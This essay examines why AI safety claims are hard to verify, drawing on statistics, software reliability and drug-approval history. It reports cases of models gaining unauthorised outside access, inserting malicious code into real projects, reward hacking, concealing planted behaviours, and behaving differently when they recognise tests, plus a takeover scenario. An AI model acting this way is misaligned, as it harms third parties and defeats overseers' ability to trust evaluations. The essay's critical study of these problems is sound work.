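# Judging AI safety claims that can be verified only years after deployment

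## What makes a safety claim slow to verify?

Companies that build large AI models publish statements about how safe those models are, usually at release and increasingly between releases. Some are narrow, such as how often a chatbot will give a certain kind of forbidden answer. Others are very broad. In October 2025 Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), judged that the models their company had deployed carried a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. (Anthropic is the developer of the Claude models.)

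A safety claim is a statement that a system, or a method for making systems safe, will not cause a stated harm under stated conditions. Navaie (2026) notes in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that decision-makers use such claims to authorise deployment, allocate funding and set policy. They have to act on these claims before anyone can check them. A claim's verification lag is the time between the decision that relies on it and the evidence that settles whether it was true.

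Every branch of engineering has some lag between making a safety claim and verifying it, though it is often short. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022) uses car safety as an example of how one would like safety testing to go. Companies crash test cars and learn roughly what a real crash would do. Drivers try the car on quiet roads, where a faulty steering wheel will probably show up. A fault that these tests miss leads to some accidents and a recall.

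AI safety claims are hard to verify because they are claims that something won't happen. A benchmark can show that a model is able to do something, but showing that it will never do something, whatever users ask of it, takes a different sort of evidence. Where the harm is grave, nobody can ethically run the system until it fails. Aircraft certifiers face a similar problem, since they aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but they have accident records and well-defined failure modes to work from. Navaie points out that AI alignment, the work of keeping a model's goals and behaviour compatible with human values, has neither.

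Four claims cover most of the range:

1. *The rate claim*: in ordinary use, this model will misbehave in a stated way in fewer than a stated share of conversations.
2. *The hidden-aim claim*: this model has no aim that it conceals from its developer.
3. *The scaling claim*: this training method, which makes today's models safe, will still work on much more capable ones.
4. *The low-risk claim*: catastrophic risk from this model is low.

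A developer can check the rate claim within weeks of release by counting. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI predicted the counts in advance in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, had the newer model write the next reply, and used a grading model to mark the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Then they ran the same grader over the newer model's real traffic. Across 60 pairs of misbehaviour and release, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a log scale, and most predictions fell within a factor of two to five. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (scoring well in training by a route the developer did not intend). The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but found 35.2 in real traffic,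 about 21 times as many.

### Where the lag comes from

The most obvious cause is that some misbehaviour is rare. A misbehaviour that occurs in 35 of 100,000 conversations will most likely not appear in a test of 1,000. Worse events tend to be rarer still, and finding them can take months even after they have happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. A first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four cases. The fourth dated from January 2026 but was discovered only in August, while Anthropic was assembling transcripts to share with METR, an independent group that evaluates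 AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. A claim in the spring of 2026 that Claude had never done such a thing would have been false, even though Anthropic already had the transcripts that disproved it.

Sometimes a safety claim is slow to verify only because nobody checks it. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on contractors' chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Someone could have discovered this at any point in those eleven months with one check of the right log.

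Other harms appear only with mass use. Williams and colleagues set out to detect any new misbehaviour that occurs in more than about 0.003% of conversations, a low threshold by the standards of testing. A service with 100 million conversations a day could still have nearly 3,000 cases a day of a misbehaviour just below that threshold. Large numbers of users also bring uses that no tester thought of. The OpenAI team could show only in retrospect that their method would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it.

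Harm can also build up over long exposure without any single bad output, and verifying a safety claim about such harm takes at least as long as the exposure. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. Over many sessions the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and offers more of them, and the user finds it harder to consider any other. A reviewer who reads one reply at a time will see nothing wrong. If the user grows more isolated, the assistant may be the cause, or isolation may have driven the user to the assistant. Distinguishing the two requires comparison groups and repeated observation. An average over all users can also hide a subgroup that comes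 to harm. The paper offers this as a mechanism to investigate, without evidence that it is common, and cites studies in which AI companions eased loneliness for a while.

The scaling claim is slow to verify because the systems it concerns do not exist yet. Karnofsky compares the position to studying human medicine with only lab mice to experiment on. In 2022 the complaint was partly that models were too weak to deceive their supervisors, which left researchers little to practise on. This is less of a problem now that researchers train models with deliberate flaws to study them, but the systems they can test are still less capable than the ones they worry about. Anthropic's alignment team acknowledges this in *Putting up Bumpers*, a proposal to surround models of roughly human-expert ability with many overlapping checks for misalignment. The team writes that it "could easily take many years"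 for a developer to become confident that an alignment process has worked, and it does not expect developers to be able to wait that long. It also expects the proposal's assumptions to start failing once systems reason much better than people do. Repeated use also makes the checks less reliable, because a developer who retrains a model until it passes is selecting slightly for models that pass without being safe.

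The most troublesome cause is that a system may behave differently when people are testing it. Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who gave his realm to the two daughters who flattered him while he still ruled. During testing, people decide whether to modify a model, shut it down or release it. A model with an ambitious aim of its own would have reason to behave well while people can still make those decisions. Later, many copies might be working with great autonomy and have opportunities to take control. No test reproduces that situation, because testers can always take back the power they give the model. Good behaviour under supervision is therefore evidence of how a model would behave with power only if it cannot tell the two situations apart or would act the same way if it could, and whether either condition holds is still in question.

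A related difficulty arises even while people are in charge. If a change in training makes a model's recorded deceptions less frequent, the record would look the same whether the model had become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when it would get caught.

Researchers might address this by reading a model's aims from its internal workings, or by training it on simulated chances to seize power. *Putting up Bumpers* argues that a model of about human ability could hardly evade half a dozen largely independent checks at once. It adds that Anthropic had seen essentially no natural case of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. The first point is somewhat persuasive, but the second is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic could not have counted a case that went unnoticed both in testing and in use.

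### Claims that time does not settle

Waiting is enough to verify the rate claim, but not the claim that the system has no hidden aim. Finding one hidden aim would refute that claim, but no number of failed searches would prove it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects formal results to this effect. In general, a finite number of observations cannot certify that such a property holds over an open-ended range of inputs. In some settings, checking whether a sufficiently flexible policy meets a strict safety requirement is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case. These results concern certainty, and evidence can still make a hidden aim improbable.

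Each new generation of models partially tests the scaling claim, but the result can mislead. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) separates true alignment from audited alignment, the figure calculated after an audit has uncovered some of the hidden failures. If a model does 900 tasks properly and hides its failure on 100 more, its true alignment is 90%. Auditors who uncover 60 of the hidden failures will calculate 900 out of 960, or about 94%, and auditors who uncover only 20 will calculate about 98%. They can correct for this if they know what share of the hidden failures they catch. Otherwise, the audited figure is only an upper bound on true alignment, and if the share they catch shrinks as models grow more capable, the audited figure can stay flat while true alignment falls towards zero.

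The claim that risk is low is the hardest to verify, because only a disaster would plainly refute it, and the absence of one proves little. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the claim into parts, including "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", and lists among its limitations that a model's capabilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale. In that report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It is hard to name an observation that would show whether the earlier rating was wrong. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify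 or disprove cleanly, and that bounding the risk is hard even over a few months.

Breaking the claim into parts helps, since outsiders can dispute one part without waiting for a catastrophe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

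### How far evidence should move belief

Where proof is late or will never come, one can still ask how much a given piece of evidence ought to change one's mind. Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it needs three numbers: the probability that the system is unsafe before the test, the test's detection power (the probability that it finds a flaw if the flaw is there), and its false-alarm rate. After a clean result,

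P(unsafe | clean) = P(unsafe) × (1 − power) ÷ [P(unsafe) × (1 − power) + P(safe) × (1 − false-alarm rate)]

Suppose that 5% of systems are unsafe, and that a test catches 60% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Of 1,000 systems, 50 are unsafe and 950 are safe. The test passes 20 of the unsafe ones and 855 of the safe ones, so a system that passes has a 20/875 probability of being unsafe, or about 2.3%. If the test catches only 20% of the unsafe systems, it passes 40 of them, and the probability is 40/895, or about 4.5%, which is barely below the original 5%. A test that flags unsafe systems at the same rate as safe ones would leave the probability at exactly 5%. Models that behave well whenever they recognise a test reduce the share of unsafe systems it catches, which moves the probability back towards 5%.

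A flag is stronger evidence than a pass. With the better test, a flag raises the probability that a system is unsafe from 5% to 24%. Most flagged systems are still safe, since only 30 of the 125 are unsafe.

Detection powers in this range are realistic for the hidden-aim claim. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. One of the guesses was right in 58.0% of runs with the best tool, 35.5% with ordinary chat alone, and 22.3% with the worst tool. With the 5% prior and 10% false-alarm rate from the example, a clean result would leave the probability of a hidden behaviour at about 2.4%, 3.6% and 4.3%, respectively.

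Those figures need some caution. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour to find, so the tests gave no false-alarm rate. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better. A bigger problem is that success depended on how the models had learned the behaviour. The best tool reached 86.6% on one group of models that had learned it from documents describing it, but its advantage over plain chat largely disappeared on models that had learned from example conversations and then had the tougher training against confessing. With a real hidden aim, nobody would know which of these cases applied.

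The starting probability matters just as much, and nobody has measured it for hidden aims. Someone who starts at 50% instead of 5% and sees the same clean result from the 60% test should end at about 31%. That is more than ten times the probability that someone starting at 5% should reach, even if both agree on everything about the test.

A few years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose one person puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 10%. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is about 95% if the first person is right and 59% if the second is. By Bayes' rule, someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should, after five such years, give the first a probability of about 62%.

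### Who has to decide in the meantime

A funder has to decide whether to pay for several more years of work on a training method whose value depends on the scaling claim. A regulator has to allow a release, delay it or attach conditions, and if it makes no decision, the release usually goes ahead. Developers face a similar choice. Axios reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. How sure a regulator should be also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

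Researchers often have little besides the original authors' word when deciding which published results to build on. In a pilot study, Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Only one person coded the papers, and the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval for the share citing any such check runs up to 27.8%.

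## How much can testing before deployment establish?

Tests of an AI model have the same limitation as Navaie's sample of ten papers. A run without failures puts only an upper bound on the failure rate, and that bound gets lower as the number of tests increases.

### What a clean run allows

Suppose a model fails, at random, on a share p of its uses, and a tester tries it n times. If the tests are independent, the probability that all of them come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Having seen no failures, the tester wants to know how large p could be. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would have given such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest p that survives solves

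(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. A model that failed at that rate would have a one-in-twenty chance of passing every test, and would fail about 30,000 times in 100 million uses. A tester would need 300 million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one failure in 100 million uses.

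A 95% confidence bound on the failure rate means that software worse than the bound has at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. It is easy to misread this as a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the bound. Calculating that probability requires stating what one believed about the failure rate before the tests.

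The simplest starting belief is a uniform prior, on which every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n clean tests, Bayes' rule turns it into the density (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging (1 − p)ᵐ, the chance of m further clean uses, over that density gives

P(no failure in the next m uses | n clean tests) = (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

Someone who has watched many conversations all go well should give roughly even odds that the same number again will all go well. If they have watched 10,000, the chance that the next 100 million will all go well is about 1 in 10,000.

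Nobody really holds a uniform prior over a commercial chatbot's failure rate, since it implies a 50% chance that the chatbot fails more than half the time. A more sensible prior might allow the same tests to establish more.

### Reliability that testing cannot reach

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined how much testing can establish about the software in aircraft, reactors and trains. The most often quoted requirement was the aircraft certifiers' limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. After t₀ hours of testing without a failure, an observer with no prior opinion should give a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to another t hours without one. The observer should therefore give even odds that the software will run as long again without failing. To reach even odds of a billion hours without a failure, the observer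 would first need to see a billion such hours in testing, which would take about 114,000 years.

They then consider an observer who has an opinion about the software before the test. The requirement was even odds of running for a million hours without failure, and the test was 1,000 hours without failure. To conclude that the software met the requirement, the observer had to be almost that confident before the test began. In one example, the observer had to start out giving a 45.8% probability to a million hours without failure, which the test raised to 50%. In another, the starting figure was 49.9%.

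Littlewood and Strigini considered several possible sources of such confidence. One is the record of the method that produced the software. With m = 1, the formula above becomes (n + 1)/(n + 2), so a method that has succeeded five times out of five has a 6/7 probability of succeeding again. They thought even this was probably optimistic, because it treats the next project as like the earlier ones. The same formula applies to the scaling claim. If a training method had kept five generations of models safe, that record alone would support about 86% confidence that it would keep the sixth safe, provided that the sixth resembled the others and the five successes were known to be real.

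Hardware engineers can use redundancy to build a very reliable system from unreliable parts if the parts fail independently. Versions of a program written by separate teams do not fail independently, because an input that one team's version handles wrongly is often hard for the others too. The same problem could affect Anthropic's proposal to surround a model with half a dozen largely independent checks. How much the checks add depends on how often they miss the same flaw, and measuring this directly is about as hard as measuring the reliability of the whole system.

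Mathematical proof offers limited help because it applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and that description can be wrong. Combining proof with testing and other evidence does raise confidence, but in one analysis the gain was modest compared with the shortfall in confidence.

Butler and Finelli, at NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot feasibly establish the reliability such software needs. A one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission corresponds to an average of about ten billion hours between failures. Testers running one copy of the system would wait about 1.14 million years on average for a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait about 114 years.

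Engineers hoped to shorten testing with reliability growth models, which predict a program's future failure rate from how its failures become less frequent as programmers fix bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted one to data from an experimental program and found that the program would reach the target failure rate after 23 fixes, but that finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They also point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failures would show that it had not. Developers who retrain an AI model every few months face this problem each time.

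Testing a language model need not take centuries, because it answers in seconds and a developer can run thousands of copies. But use grows along with testing capacity, and the ratio of tests to uses limits what testing can establish. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

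In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that the original argument still held nearly twenty years later. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests affordable, so the doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment worked and whether the "oracle" (whatever decides if an output was correct) could be trusted. The concern about the oracle still applies in AI testing, where the oracle is often another model.

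They also pointed out that they had never proposed a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, though other writers commonly credited them with one. They thought it absurd to apply the same limit to every system. They would now put much more emphasis on confidence, meaning the probability that a stated reliability claim is true. Meanwhile, requirements had tightened faster than the means of checking them had improved. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for its predecessor.

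If nobody can show that software is reliable enough, engineers can design the system to rely on it less. Under British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, which in practice meant adding separate protection. Alternatively, a regulator can accept a less strict requirement, at least early in a system's life, and admit that this is a political decision about acceptable risk.

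### Cautious priors and tests that go wrong together

The result depends heavily on the prior, but assessors can seldom justify a complete one. An assessor might be willing to say only "I am 75% confident that this fails less than once in 100,000 demands". Infinitely many priors fit that statement. Conservative Bayesian inference updates each of them on the test results and takes the lowest resulting confidence, so the answer doesn't rely on favourable beliefs that the assessor never stated.

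This caution requires much more testing. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) start from a uniform prior. Under that prior, software must handle 4,602 demands without failure before one can be 99% sure that it will handle the next 46. They then keep only the probabilities that the prior assigns to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. Under the worst prior consistent with those three probabilities, the software must handle 46,861 demands without failure, about ten times as many. A single failure raises the two totals to 9,229 and 52,320. Under some vaguer priors, no number of successes after a single failure is enough to meet the target.

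All of these calculations assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao drop that assumption by describing the software with two numbers: x, the probability that it fails on any given test, and λ, the probability that it fails a test right after failing the previous one. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, results tend to come in runs. If λ = 1, every test has the same result as the first, so the later tests add no evidence. Software with a failure probability of one in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, whether there are ten tests or ten million.

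An assessor will usually be unsure whether the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao modelled an assessor with a 5% suspicion that results were positively correlated and a 5% suspicion that they were negatively correlated. They then calculated the lowest confidence the assessor could have that the failure probability was under one in 10,000. As tests without failures accumulated, that confidence rose to a peak and then fell towards zero.

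Good results can, surprisingly, lower confidence, because even fairly good software, if it has any faults, should eventually fail in a long enough series of independent tests. If it never does, it becomes more likely that the tests are all too easy or that the oracle is missing the failures. The suspicion of negative correlation made no noticeable difference. The drop in confidence is a worst case, and an assessor with more definite beliefs need not reach it. Still, a 5% doubt about independence is small, and a conventional calculation ignores it.

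The result changes if the software might have no faults whatever. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao show that an endless clean run then no longer destroys confidence, because it is just what faultless software would produce. The lowest justifiable confidence climbs towards a ceiling of

θ ÷ [θ + (1 − b)φ]

where θ is the initial probability that there are no faults, φ is the initial probability that results are positively correlated, and b is the failure rate that the assessor wants to rule out. With θ at 70%, φ at 5% and a small b, the ceiling is about 93%. No number of further clean tests can raise it.

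Salako and Zhao do not think anyone can expect the software in a self-driving car to be faultless, and the same surely applies to the rate claim about a chatbot. The hidden-aim claim is different, because a model may have no hidden aim. Clean tests support that claim, but only up to a limit. Beyond it, the developer needs evidence that the tests would not all miss the same thing. In some of Salako and Zhao's scenarios, an assessor who has seen some failures ends up more confident than one who has seen none, presumably because isolated failures show that the tests do not all come out the same way.

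### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Counting passes and failures doesn't show how close each pass came to failure. A language model's answers are partly random, so the same query can draw a refusal 99 times and a harmful answer on the hundredth. A tester who asks once will probably record a pass. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, instead estimate each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. In this example it is 1%.

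Their forecast then works as follows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p for every query in the evaluation set.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). A higher probability gives a higher score.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share S of evaluation queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b.
4. The worst of n queries should be about as bad as the level that only one query in n reaches. Put S = 1/n into the line, solve for ψ, and convert the answer back into a probability.

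The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the far end of a distribution takes one of three shapes. If that shape is the Gumbel, a plot of log S against the score is nearly a straight line. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect the Gumbel, then check whether the forecasts come true.

Suppose, for example, that in a test of 1,000 queries the worst 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and the worst 0.1% at least 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, ignoring the minus sign. On a straight line, it shrinks by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold, to 2.25 at 10,000 queries and about 1.69 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would therefore elicit the behavior about 2% of the time, although the highest probability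 in the test was about 1 in 1,000.

The same fit gives the probability that at least one of n queries goes wrong. This probability can be high even when no single query is very dangerous, because many small probabilities add up.

To test the method, the team had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured how several Claude models responded. They then used a small set of queries to forecast the risk from the worst query in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They also tested a simpler log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. It underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the team's method. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because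 a developer who relies on them will think a release is safer than it is.

This result is impressive for such a small test, but the forecasts could still be far off. Across all the set sizes the team tried, the forecast of the worst query was off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the baseline. Most of the forecasts also concerned the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment, where any answer containing the key fact counted, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

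The method also worked on misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The team varied the standing instructions that tell a model its job, and forecast how likely the model was to pick the bad option in a multiple-choice question. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The team cautions that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behavior in open-ended situations.

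The method can estimate the rates of rarer failures than the rule of three can, but it needs stronger assumptions. It assumes that the line stays straight beyond the last data point, and a line fitted to ten points is uncertain. The largest jump the team tried was about three powers of ten, while going from 10,000 tests to 100 million uses takes four. The method also assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which can fail because attackers adapt to the model and users find new uses for it. A developer can reduce the mismatch by drawing test queries from past use, as OpenAI did when it simulated deployment with real conversations. But even a representative set of queries will give misleading results if the model can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result.

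### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, under test. Each calculation so far has treated a test as a sample of the model's behaviour in use. If a flawed model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, its results no longer represent that behaviour. They are not independent either, because the same recognition leads the model to pass all of these tests. Salako and Zhao's assessor worried about this kind of positive correlation, and evaluation awareness is a specific reason to suspect it.

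Recent models often recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5.2. In Anthropic's automated audits, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connected the model's belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts. Among earlier models, Opus 5.5 did so in 36%, Mythos 5.1 in 35% and Opus 5 in 32%.

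The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published a higher figure in December 2026. It reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The two rates are not directly comparable, because AISI counted cases in which the model considered the possibility, while Anthropic counted those in which the idea affected what the model did.

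As a rough calculation, suppose that a flawed model recognises a share r of its n tests and behaves perfectly in those, but behaves in the rest as it would in use. Only (1 − r)n tests can then reveal the flaw, so the rule of three's upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/[(1 − r)n]. With 10,000 clean tests and r at 43%, the bound rises from 0.03% to about 0.05%, a tolerable increase. With r at 96%, only 400 tests can reveal the flaw, and the bound rises to 0.75%, which would allow up to 750,000 failures in 100 million uses.

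The second figure is probably too pessimistic, because a model that considers whether it is in a test may still behave as it otherwise would. But the calculation is also optimistic in assuming that the tests the model fails to recognise are a fair sample of all the tests. The scenarios that matter most are those that give the model a chance to do something drastic, and they may well be the ones that look most artificial.

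The calculation depends on how a model's behaviour changes when it thinks it is being tested, and that figure is missing. cheema objects that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 takes a situation for a test but gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changes what the model does. A model has what cheema calls evaluation invariance if it behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic asks for this in its constitution for Claude, the document that describes how the model should behave, but that does not show that the model behaves this way.

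A model's belief that it is being tested can accompany worse behaviour as well as better, and the belief can be false. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, the earlier model Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into software maintained by real people unconnected with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A model that mistook ordinary use for a test might also behave worse.

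Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement may come from better training or from the newer models knowing that they were being tested.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves much less weight.

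## Can an early measurement stand in for a late outcome?

Doctors who test a cancer drug want to know whether it helps patients live longer, which can take years to establish, but they can see within months whether tumours shrink. Tumour size serves as a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement used in place of the late outcome that matters. AI developers do something similar when they report how often a model refuses dangerous requests, because the outcome that matters is whether anyone comes to harm. Medicine has decades of experience with surrogates, including some bad failures.

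### What a surrogate has to capture

Correlation is not enough. Patients with smaller tumours may live longer on average, but a drug that shrinks tumours could still shorten lives if it does damage elsewhere. Ross Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, therefore proposed a strict condition: the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the true outcome. Among patients with the same surrogate history, those who received the treatment and those who did not must go on to have the outcome at the same rate. With W for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the late outcome,

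P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

Anyone who knows S learns nothing more about Y from knowing W.

Suppose 3% of heart patients with few irregular beats die each year, and 6% of those with many. A drug raises the share of patients with few irregular beats from 20% to 80%. If Prentice's condition holds, the drug lowers the death rate from 5.4% to 3.6%. But suppose the drug also harms the heart in some other way, adding three percentage points to every patient's risk. The death rate among treated patients is then 6.6%, higher than the 5.4% without the drug, even though the drug reduces irregular beats just as much.

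An early measurement failed to stand in for a late outcome in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and they had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and the researchers randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo. After ten months on average, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial.

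Every patient in this comparison had already responded well on the surrogate, so the deaths cannot be explained by the drugs failing to control some patients' heartbeats. Among the 1,498 patients in the fuller results, more of those on the drugs died of arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent (43 against 16), and of other heart problems (17 against 5). The researchers could not identify the mechanism. Non-fatal problems such as heart failure were about equally common in both groups, so tracking them would not have revealed the danger.

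People can also read too much into a surrogate's failure. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of how doctors use one of the drugs, objects that they extended the CAST result from heart attack survivors to patients with quite different heart conditions without direct evidence.

### Approving drugs before the outcome is known

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had a formal procedure, called *accelerated approval*, for approving drugs based on surrogates. A company may sell a drug for a serious condition once trials show an effect on a surrogate that the FDA considers reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to check whether the drug provides that benefit. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial succeeds, and can withdraw approval for that disease if it fails.

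The evidence at the time of accelerated approval is often thin. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 102 cancer indications that the FDA later converted to full approval. The main measure was the response rate in 86 of them, roughly the share of patients whose cancer shrank or went into remission. The median trial had 143 patients, and 70 of the 102 trials had no comparison group.

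Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, followed 90 cancer indications that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. By November 2024, the FDA had judged the benefit verified for 51, confirmatory trials were still outstanding for 23, and 16 had been withdrawn. Randomised trials had found a survival benefit for 27 of the 90 indications and none for 30. For the other 33, the effect on survival was still unknown.

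Only 25 of the 51 verified indications had evidence of longer survival. The FDA converted the other 26 to regular approval based, again, on surrogate endpoints. Patients may also value benefits other than longer survival, and 14 of the 35 confirmatory trials that reported on quality of life in Tibau and Hwang's sample found an improvement. Still, a confirmatory trial that measures another surrogate does little to resolve the original doubt.

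Naci and colleagues also estimated that early access to the drugs gave about 179,000 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, a combined total of about 76,000 extra years of life. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, accounted for 68.4% of that gain. The extra cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. That average covers a range from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer.

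Breast cancer had such poor results partly because of delay. Three of its six indications extended survival, but those left the early-access stage after 16 months on average, while the ones without a survival benefit stayed in it for 36 months. As a result, most patients with early access received a drug that did not help them live longer.

### Why confirmation comes late

For cancer indications granted accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022, Tibau and colleagues found that conversion to regular approval took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal took a median of 3.8. Conversion took a median of 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial was under way at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.6 years when it was not. Companies had not started 21 of the 102 confirmatory trials when the FDA granted accelerated approval. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require that a trial be under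 way before accelerated approval or start within a set time after it.

Drug companies have little financial reason to finish confirmatory trials quickly. Naci and colleagues note that the price of a cancer drug does not rise when a confirmatory trial shows longer survival, and the company can lose the approval if the result is negative. Conversion to regular approval took a median of 2.2 years for indications with a survival benefit and 3.7 years for those without, so a long delay is weak evidence that a drug does not extend survival.

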